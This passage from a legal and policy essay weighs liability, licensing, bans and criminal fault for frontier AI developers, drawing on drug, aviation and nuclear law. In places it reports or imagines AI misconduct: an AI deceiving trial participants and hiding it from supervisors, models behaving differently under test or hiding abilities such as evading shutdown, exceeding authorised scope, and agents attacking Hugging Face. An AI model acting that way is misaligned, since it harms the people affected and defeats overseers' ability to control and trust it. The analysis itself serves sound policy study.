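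That is the only financial cap, since compensation has no limit. The bill contains no defence of reasonable care, but a developer could still deny that its model caused the harm or argue that its contribution was too remote. Under Section 8, claimants can still bring other claims, including negligence, and a companion bill by Tsalidis (2026) would class frontier models as products. The suggested effective date in Section 9 is 90 days after enactment.

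The bill's narrow scope answers much of the critique in Zachary Henderson's *Rethinking Robot Liability* (*Boston College Law Review*, February 2026). Henderson objects to strict liability for all AI harms because a treadmill that uses AI is far less dangerous than a demolition robot. The bill excludes single-purpose tools, and Henderson himself favours tailored legislation where an AI activity could cause a catastrophe. He also argues that no theory of tort law justifies separate rules for AI, but the law already treats blasting differently from driving because of the risk that remains after reasonable care. A special rule for frontier models needs the same justification, and it would be arbitrary if the risk that remains turned out to be ordinary.

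The thresholds create their own problems. A developer whose models killed 99 people in a year would owe nothing under the bill, but one more death would make it liable for all 100. Adding up deaths over a year also brings back the objection about benefits to others. Suppose that 200 million people ask a model for medical advice, and that its mistakes kill 100 of them in a year while its good advice saves 10,000. The developer would be strictly liable for a catastrophe even though the model saved far more people than it killed.

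### Harm that exceeds the developer's assets

Strict liability deters a developer only up to the amount that it can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines that a company with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the less destructive option.

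He also gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The table shows the developer's expected cost (the price of the programme plus the expected damages), assuming that the developer can pay at most $5 billion in damages and that a court applying negligence would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

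| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

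The developer does best with the basic programme under strict liability and with the advanced one under negligence, where the advanced programme frees it from paying damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence works better when a developer could go bankrupt. He thinks negligence also encourages the comprehensive programme, but his figures do not support this. Even with no precautions, the developer expects to lose only 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million. No rule that depends on the developer's own assets would give a purely self-interested company a reason to spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme, although that programme is by far the best for everyone.

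Weil would require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or enough capital to cover the risk itself, could not deploy the model. The policy in this example would not have to cover the full $200 billion. The comprehensive programme costs $150 million more than the advanced one and cuts the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points, so it pays for itself once the amount at stake exceeds:

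$150 million ÷ 0.004 = $37.5 billion

This works only if the insurer can tell how much each programme reduces the risk and charge accordingly, but insurers can't verify a model's disposition any better than developers can. They could charge a high premium as a precaution, which would at least reward restrictions whose effects they can check, such as limited permissions. If they refused cover, the insurance requirement would amount to a ban.

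The model bill does not require insurance, although the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns of failures too large for any insurer to cover. If so, victims of the worst disasters would win judgments that nobody could pay, and developers would know this when deciding how much to spend on safety.

Henson prefers a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power. Each operator buys a first layer of insurance. If an accident costs more than that layer covers, every operator in the country contributes to a second layer, up to a limit. After a serious enough accident, operators give up their legal defences, so victims need to prove only that the accident caused their losses. Shared payments would suit AI in one respect, since a developer that had to help pay for its rivals' disasters would want those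 rivals to be careful.

Weil rejects this model because the Act also caps the industry's liability and leaves the public to bear the rest. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power, since regulators know how to make reactors safe, but not for frontier AI, where no known rules would make systems safe. A cap also weakens incentives as insolvency does, because a developer has no reason to prevent losses above the amount it would have to pay. The American nuclear scheme provides about $16 billion in total, less than half the $37.5 billion needed in the example.

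### Damages for near misses

Weil has another answer to insolvency, which is to charge developers for catastrophes that could have happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, tricks or pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is:

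0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would add this sum, $20 million for each participant, to the compensation as punitive damages. The developer may be able to pay it after a small accident, but a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. A legislature could keep the participants from receiving the whole windfall by directing part of such awards to an AI safety fund, as Weil also proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

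American courts would resist this. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation, whereas Weil's would be 200 times. He acknowledges both obstacles. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the limit on the ratio, which comes from the Constitution.

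The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If experts could only put the chance of catastrophe between 0.01 and 5 per cent, the punitive damages could be anywhere from $100 million to $50 billion. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk involves such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can at least use evidence of how the system failed. That is a fair argument for preferring a jury's estimate to that of a regulator, which has to judge the same model before release, but it does not help a developer work out what it might owe.

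Developers would pay for the full risk only if every deployment of this kind led to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, they would pay an average of $200 million for each $2 billion of risk. A court could correct this by multiplying the award by ten, to $20 billion, but that might bankrupt the developer.

Weil accepts that the method fails if small accidents rarely precede large ones. He has also conceded that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore award these damages only where the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

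### What developers choose to find out

Under strict liability, a developer owes less in damages if it prevents harm, even by a method that no competitor uses. Weil considers this an important advantage over negligence, which requires only established safety practices. Strict liability would also correct a weakness of best available practice, since a developer that invented a better monitor would save money by using it.

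Ramakrishnan worries more that strict liability would discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. Records showing that a model is dangerous help victims prove that it caused their injuries. In a negligence case, the same records can also help the developer by showing that it tested carefully. Under strict liability they don't help the developer in this way, and they may still lead a jury to award punitive damages. He also points out that a developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps logs that could link the model to a cyberattack. If it published the model's parameters instead, victims might never learn which model the attacker had used. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold the decision to publish against the developer, because publishing is the riskier form of release.

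The two effects give a developer a reason to look for dangers that it can fix and to keep quiet about those that it cannot. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to keep quiet through two measures that the model bill lacks: requiring developers to keep test records and logs, and telling courts to presume causation where a developer has not kept them.

Instead of strict liability, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide. He also considers a stronger version, under which the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. That version is close to a procedures defence, except that a developer who failed to prove reasonable care would pay damages rather than be convicted. Courts would have to decide whether the developer's care was adequate, which strict liability avoids. Ramakrishnan concludes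 that no liability rule is enough by itself, and that government bodies or independent experts must also check, before any harm occurs, how developers investigate and reduce risks.

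## A requirement not to deploy without proof of safety

Strict liability lets a developer release a dangerous model if it is willing to pay for any resulting harm. A proof-of-safety regime would make it illegal to release a model without proof that it is safe, even if no harm followed. But if no known method can prove that a frontier model is safe, such a rule might prohibit all frontier models.

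### Bans, licences and duties to stop

Proposed rules for keeping unsafe models out of use include bans, licensing laws and duties to stop. Only a licensing law is strictly a proof-of-safety regime, because it makes a system unlawful until a regulator has examined the developer's evidence and given permission. A ban prohibits a type of system whatever evidence its developer offers. A duty to stop lets developers go ahead unless they conclude, or ought to conclude, that the risk is unacceptable.

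These rules differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier example, the model's chance of causing a £200 million loss lies between 0.01 and 5 per cent, so it could be above or below the limit of 0.1 per cent.

| Rule | Who decides before release | Can the developer release this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on models of this type | Parliament, for the whole type | No, and better evidence would not help |
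| Licence | A regulator | Not until the developer can show that the chance is below 0.1 per cent |
| Duty to stop | The developer | Yes, if it judges that the chance is below 0.1 per cent, although a court might later disagree |

### Drug approval and thalidomide

American law required evidence of a drug's safety well before thalidomide. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the company could begin selling.

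The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Kelsey had not known about the birth defects, but kept the drug off the market because the company had not shown that it was safe. A proof-of-safety regime is meant to work this way, although Merrell could have started selling the drug if she had done nothing.

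Congress removed that default in October 1962. Since then a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval, and it must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The FDA must refuse a drug if the company has not tested its safety with "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", a requirement that resembles best available practice. But it must also refuse if the company has done all those tests and the results "do not show" that the drug is safe. Under the same rules, a frontier AI developer might run every reasonable test and still be refused because the results did not establish whether its system was safe.

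The FDA approves drugs without requiring certainty that they are safe. It weighs risks against benefits, so it accepts side effects in cancer treatments that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. International guidelines suggest testing a drug for long-term use on about 1,500 people before approval. If none of them has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to one patient in 500, by the 3/n rule. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

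### Aircraft and reactors

The most demanding numerical target comes from civil aviation. A failure of an aircraft's systems that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion for each hour of flight. European guidance explains where the figure comes from. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faulty systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind:

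(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Engineers calculate whether a design meets the target from the known failure rates of its parts. If an aircraft can fly with any one of its three hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion. This is correct only if the systems fail independently. In 1989, debris from an engine that broke apart cut all three hydraulic systems on a United Airlines DC-10, and more than 100 people died in the crash landing.

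Aviation regulators make an exception for software. The industry's standard for flight software, DO-178C, requires evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked a program, but does not assign it a failure rate. Butler and Finelli's calculations show why nobody could test a program to that level. Regulators therefore rely on judging the procedures used to develop the part of an aircraft that most resembles AI. They have better grounds for doing so than an AI regulator would, because engineers write flight software to a detailed specification and can inspect every line.

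American nuclear law uses almost the same terms as the procedures defence. Regulators must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and may license a reactor only if they have "reasonable assurance" that it will not endanger people. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a federal appeals court held that adequate protection does not require zero risk, but that regulators may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate.

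The Commission also uses a target of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With more than 90 reactors in the United States, that allows about one accident a century. Engineers estimate the risk by listing events that could start an accident, then working out how likely each event is and how likely the safety systems are to fail. The estimate can be badly wrong if they leave out an event or underestimate it. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was more than twice as high as the one the plant's owner had planned for.

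### Whether AI has an equivalent

Regulators in these industries accept incomplete evidence because they have good reasons to think it predicts performance in use. A drug works in much the same way in trial participants as it will in later patients. Aircraft engineers know how often a pump fails, and nuclear engineers understand reactor physics well.

Frontier developers lack most of these advantages. They cannot run enough tests to rule out rare failures, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They also cannot calculate a neural network's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, because nobody knows those rates.

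The closest equivalent is evidence about containment. Suppose ministers would accept one AI disaster in 100 years, and people give frontier models a trillion tasks a year. The acceptable chance of disaster is then one in 100 trillion per task, and a developer would need about 300 trillion clean tests to show that a model meets that limit. If permissions and isolation ensured that only one task in a million could lead to a disaster, there would be 100 million such tasks in a century, and 300 million clean tests would be enough. That is still a huge number of tests, and they would have to resemble real use. But most of the evidence would be about the restrictions, which engineers can examine much as they examine a reactor's containment building.

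A regulator could therefore license many restricted uses on reasonable evidence. For an agent that needs dangerous access, such as one that runs a hospital's computers, requiring a demonstrated failure rate would amount to a ban for now, and so would a ceiling on residual risk. If the regulator accepted expert judgement instead, it would be deciding whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which requiring proof of safety had seemed to make unnecessary.

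It would still be better to ask that question before release. No disaster would have happened yet, so hindsight could not distort the regulator's decision, and a developer that failed to persuade the regulator would be unable to release its product rather than face conviction. But someone would have to take responsibility for approving the release. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a 2024 law firm article, reports that Britain's AI institute had said it would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

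Parliament would also have to decide whether a licence protects the developer from liability if the model later causes harm. American law varies by product. In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection sue the drug's maker, although the FDA had approved the warning label. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), it held that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's claim. For a failure-to-prevent offence, a licence could reasonably count as proof of adequate procedures unless the developer had withheld evidence from the regulator or ignored a later warning.

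### Rules that leave the decision to the developer

The European Union already has a version of the duty to stop. The safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to signatories that develop the most capable models. Each signatory defines levels of risk, mainly by what its model can do, and explains which it would accept. It must leave a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable.

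The code does not set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, so each developer chooses its own limit and judges whether it has complied. The safety margin is a sensible response to unreliable tests, but a developer cannot calculate how large it should be without knowing how unreliable the tests are. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Forkast, a news site, reports that the Commission has sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies.

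In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition. The final law takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's 2025 law, relies on published safety plans and incident reports. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar prohibition in 2024.

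The original RAISE Act would have required the state to show that a model's risk was unreasonable, rather than requiring the developer to prove the model safe. The developer would therefore often have had the advantage when the risk could not be measured. The Act would still have made releasing an unreasonably risky model unlawful in itself, which few other rules do.

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords amended the Crime and Policing Bill to make it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary, says this covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety for adult users. For children it also covered pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. The amendment would have required companies to assess and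 deal with identifiable risks before making a chatbot available in Britain, and offenders could have gone to prison for up to five years.

The government opposed the offence and preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, under which a regulator supervises how companies handle harmful content. The bill has since become law. According to Westminster Brief, which publishes parliamentary proceedings, a minister has said the new Act lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content. The government's approach therefore seems to have replaced the Lords' offence.

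### Proposals for a regulator that can say no

Two parliamentary committees have asked for stronger controls before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, including the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release" and the lack of powers to halt deployment. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL reports that a new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent checks of safety claims, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

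The committee's phrase "safety-proof evidence" suggests a strict test, but SCL describes the missing safeguard as a mandatory safety assessment under independent scrutiny. An honest assessment could conclude that nobody knows whether the model is safe. If the developer could then deploy it unless the regulator intervened, the law would resemble American drug law before 1962, and a busy or timid regulator would let models through by doing nothing. To require proof of safety, the bill would have to make deployment unlawful until the regulator approves it.

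According to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September that British regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor prevent their release. The committee proposed a body that could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) reports an objection from the technology sector that no AI product reaches the market in a final version, because developers keep updating it.

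Aviation regulators require approval for major design changes, and the business committee likewise wants a new assessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. But it can be hard to tell which changes to a model are material. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. A regulator might have considered this a minor change, but the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions.

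Campaigners have proposed full licensing. The Future of Life Institute would require the developer of an advanced system to prove that it is suitable for release. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has proposed licences for developers, large computing facilities and companies that build on licensed models. Developers would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system if its risk is unacceptable. A regulator can check whether such a plan is complete much more easily than whether it will work.

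The British government has preferred to regulate AI where people use it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of Parliament asked about independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. The minister Kanishka Narayan answered in April that regulating AI where it is used suited "the vast majority" of AI systems. A hospital regulator can judge whether an AI tool suits a hospital but has no control over a model that attacks the hospital from outside.

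### Bills to ban superintelligence

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, in September 2026. The bill would ban AI systems that can seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that offenders could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have to seek a global ban. The government would also have to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system.

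According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and this one was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq.

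US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called the bill "forthcoming", and Forkast reported that it had no cosponsors. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Something like licensing would presumably then replace the pause.

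These bans depend on what a system can do, which tests reveal better than what it is disposed to do. A regulator would not have to prove that a superintelligent system was hostile, but it would need to know which systems the ban covered. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could arguably cover models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

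The British definition avoids this problem because it is based on whether a system could overcome human authorities, but nobody could safely test that in full. A regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into networks or evading shutdown, which a model might deliberately hide.

### What companies have done voluntarily

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI later told MPs that "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC.

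The decision is good evidence that current tests can justify withholding a model. OpenAI did not need to know the probability of a disaster to see that the model ignored limits too often. But the decision cost OpenAI less than it might appear, because it could go on selling an older model, GPT-6 Astra. A company can also set its own standard too low, even if it applies that standard sincerely. GPT-6 Astra had passed OpenAI's review, and OpenAI discovered only after releasing it that it underperformed on safety research.

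Anthropic's policy moved in the other direction. In 2023 the company promised to pause training or delay deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

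Anthropic delayed training a new model in November, so it has not given up restraint. But it can now choose when to exercise that restraint, and Mondaq reports that it decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. These choices make a fairly strong case for a legal rule. If developers keep going mainly because their competitors will, a rule that stops everyone removes that reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to agree in part. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that he proposed legislation in a November essay, with independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

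OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence agencies gave them convincing evidence that it was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both qualified this promise, because other companies sometimes host their models and the developers cannot always switch those copies off. This is a reason to establish whether a model is safe before releasing it.

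### Foreign competitors

Governments can make the same argument about other countries that Anthropic made about other companies. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has made winning the AI race with China a priority, and he has dismissed the need for international safeguards. Britain is in an even weaker position because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

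The British government used this argument against an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down if they posed a catastrophic risk. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere, according to Mondaq.

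That is true, but it is a weaker argument than the government suggested, because a country can refuse a product it did not make. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the American regulator did. Britain could likewise forbid hospitals and banks to use an unlicensed AI model, wherever it was made. This would protect them from failures of their own systems, but not from an attack by a model run abroad.

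A national rule therefore covers only some of the danger, and its supporters need agreements with other countries to cover the rest. Burnham wants such an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. A country with leading developers can achieve more alone, because it can regulate training as well as sales, but it has more to lose if its rivals continue.

### The cost of delay

A requirement to prove safety can do harm by keeping useful things from people. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that the losses to patients exceeded the gains. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the missing drugs might not have worked. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can identify the patients an unavailable drug would have saved. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious,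 because the public will blame them for a bad drug but seldom for a late one.

The business committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those gains would come from AI in general, much of which would remain lawful under the requirement, so holding back one frontier model would cost far less than that.

Suppose that a year's delay costs £4 billion in lost benefits, and that a disaster would cost £200 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than:

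£4 billion ÷ £200 billion = 2 percentage points

A year's delay could reduce the risk substantially if researchers use it to find a better way to test or contain the model. If they learn nothing, the developer will have the same evidence at the end of the year, and the regulator must either extend the delay or accept the risk it refused before. Drug companies can usually get missing evidence by running another trial, but AI developers may need a scientific discovery. A licensing law therefore makes more sense if someone also funds the research.

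### Harm before release

A rule about deployment does not prevent harm that occurs while a company is still building and testing its product. The drug company Merrell never got permission to sell thalidomide in America, but it gave the drug to more than 1,000 doctors as part of supposed trials, and they gave it to nearly 20,000 patients. The FDA counted 17 affected babies born in the United States, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. The 1962 reforms therefore tightened the rules on human trials as well as on sales. A ban on public release would also not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during an internal test.

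The business committee wants safeguards to apply during development, and its regulator could pause high-risk training and testing. A developer cannot prove that a model is safe before training it, because there is no model to test yet. But the developer can show that its computers are isolated, its security would keep thieves out, and its staff can stop the training. A training licence should therefore depend mainly on containment, and the developer would need a separate licence to connect the finished model to the outside world.

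American reactors long went through two stages of this kind, with a permit to build and a later licence to operate. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission allowed a company to start building the experimental Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its own advisers said there was not enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v Electricians* (1961), because the Commission would have to make a full safety finding before the reactor could operate. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that the Commission would find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had spent millions on construction. The Commission licensed the reactor, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, although nobody was injured.

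An AI regulator would face the same pressure after a developer had spent billions on training. It could reduce that pressure by publishing the conditions for release before training starts. The developer would then know what evidence it needed and could decide whether the investment was worth the risk of refusal.

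## Whether a developer who followed best available practice deserves conviction

Where no licensing law applies, a developer may lawfully run a frontier model that nobody can prove safe. Suppose a developer takes every possible precaution, but its model disables a hospital's computers and patients die. There may be good reasons to make the developer pay compensation, but a criminal conviction needs a different justification. Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, quotes the Australian lawyer Avinash Singh, who says no current offence in his country covers harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence. A failure-to-prevent offence would fill that gap, but Singh questions whether criminal law is suited to behaviour that may be unpredictable.

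### The argument from fair opportunity

The main argument against convicting this developer runs as follows:

1. A criminal conviction expresses blame.
2. It is fair to blame someone for a wrong only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it.
3. A developer that followed best available practice had no such opportunity, because it did everything possible.
4. Therefore it is unjust to convict that developer.

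The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the best-known defence of the second premise in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He thought the state punishes mainly to reduce crime, but should punish only people who had the capacity and a fair chance to obey the law. This limit lets people avoid punishment through their own choices. Under strict liability, anyone could be convicted for an unavoidable accident.

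Hart thought that people who did not intend to do wrong can still deserve punishment if they carelessly failed to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken and that they were capable of taking. A developer that followed best available practice seems not to deserve punishment by this standard, since it took every precaution that existed and could not have used methods that nobody had invented.

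Later writers disagree about how far the principle extends. In *Is Strict Liability Always Wrong?* (2005), Andrew Simester objects most strongly to strict liability for crimes that carry a stigma, because people will assume the defendant behaved badly when it may not have. Andrew Ashworth argued in 2010 that no one should go to prison without proof of fault. A company cannot go to prison, so Ashworth's rule would protect the developer's directors but not the developer. Simester's objection does apply to the developer, because a conviction over hospital deaths would badly damage its reputation.

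### How courts treat crimes without fault

English judges start from a presumption much like Hart's principle. Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, let rooms in an Oxfordshire farmhouse and visited occasionally to collect the rent. In 1967 police found that people had been smoking cannabis there. Sweet had not known, but magistrates fined her £25 for being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose.

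The House of Lords quashed Sweet's conviction in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Lord Reid said that when a statute does not mention a guilty mind, courts presume that Parliament did not mean to convict people who were in no way blameworthy. He accepted strict liability for minor regulatory offences, but distinguished them from serious offences, where a conviction carries a stigma. In *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000), the Lords confirmed that the presumption applies to every statutory offence unless Parliament has indicated otherwise.

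In *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v Attorney General of Hong Kong* (1984), prosecutors charged a building company and two of its employees after someone removed part of a temporary support that the approved plans required. The Privy Council held that the company could be convicted only if it knew about the change, but that it did not have to know the change was material, even though the offence carried up to three years in prison. The judges allowed strict liability on this point because the law protected public safety, but they also required that strict liability help achieve the law's purpose, in this case by making builders more vigilant.

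That condition is hard to satisfy if a developer already takes every precaution. The threat of conviction could then affect only whether it runs the model.

In *R v City of Sault Ste Marie* (1978), prosecutors charged a city with polluting a creek and a river after it hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish. Justice Dickson, writing for the Supreme Court of Canada, held that for public welfare offences such as pollution, the prosecution has to prove only the prohibited act, but the defendant escapes conviction if it proves that it took all reasonable care. Canadian lawyers call this "strict liability", a middle category between offences that require proof of a guilty mind and "absolute liability", where care is no defence. Dickson doubted that removing the defence would make anyone safer, since people who already take every reasonable precaution are unlikely to take more. He added that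 judges hear evidence of care anyway when they choose a sentence.

Hong Kong's highest court recognised a similar compromise in *Hin Lin Yee and Another v. HKSAR* (2010). Before that, according to Tanner De Witt's *Halfway house in criminal strict liability offences*, Hong Kong courts followed the English approach of asking whether the statute displaced the presumption of a guilty mind.

The procedures defence also has this structure. If Parliament included it, a court could convict a developer that had followed best available practice only if the developer failed to prove that running the model was reasonable.

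### The decision to run the model

The third premise is false as it stands, because the developer could have avoided the harm by not running the model. The developer also knew, when it decided to run the model, that some risk remained.

Criminal law often faults people for choosing to start something they cannot later control. In *People v Decina* (1956), a driver had an epileptic seizure and his car killed four children. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he had known that he might have one and had chosen to drive alone. New York's highest court allowed the prosecution to rely on that choice.

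*R v Muhamad* (2002) concerned an English offence of contributing to one's own insolvency by gambling. The defendant's lawyer argued that one element of the offence, a bankruptcy petition within two years of the gambling, was outside a gambler's control. The Court of Appeal still held that the prosecution did not have to prove fault.

This reasoning can go too far, as Sweet's case shows. The prosecution argued that anyone who let rooms to "beatniks" did it at their own peril. Lord Reid replied that hundreds of thousands of people let rooms or manage homes, and no amount of vigilance can stop every tenant or guest from smoking cannabis. Sweet was not blameworthy for letting the rooms, even though she could have avoided the offence by leaving them empty.

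An AI developer is more to blame than Sweet was, because it knew of a specific danger and the possible harm was much more serious. It is more like the driver who knew about his seizures, although even he might have been blameless if they had been rare enough.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a food chain faced charges over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He conceded that sanitary conditions were part of his responsibilities. According to Casebriefs' *United States v. Park*, he could have avoided liability only by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, and the dissent described the majority's standard as one of negligence. A developer that runs its own model cannot claim, as an officer might, that it was powerless because someone else made the decision.

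Section 10.1 of Australia's Criminal Code provides a similar defence for offences that do not require fault. It excuses a defendant if the harm came from a "non-human act or event" that the defendant did not control and could not reasonably have guarded against. A developer might argue that this describes its model's behaviour, but it controlled whether the model ran, so it would have to persuade the court that nobody could reasonably have expected it to hold the model back.

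In *A Critique of the Correspondence Principle in Criminal Law* (1995), Jeremy Horder argued that someone who deliberately wrongs another person changes their own moral position, and may fairly have to answer for worse harm than they foresaw. For example, a man who punches a stranger may deserve blame for the death if the stranger falls and dies. Ashworth objected in 2008 that a minor wrong does not justify blaming someone for a far greater harm. Even if Horder is right, his argument applies to the developer only if running the model wronged people, which depends on whether the developer had a good enough reason to expose them to the risk.

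### Excuse and justification

The developer's claim that nobody could have done more resembles an excuse, which admits that an act was wrong but denies blame, as when someone acts under a threat. The claim explains only why the model was not safer. To explain why it ran the model, the developer needs a justification, which denies that the act was wrong, as when a surgeon cuts a patient open to save her life.

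| The developer's plea | Type | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| It did not know that models could do this | Excuse | Very little for kinds of misbehaviour that researchers have already reported |
| Nobody knew how to make the model safer | Excuse | It answers a charge of missing safeguards, but not a charge of running the model |
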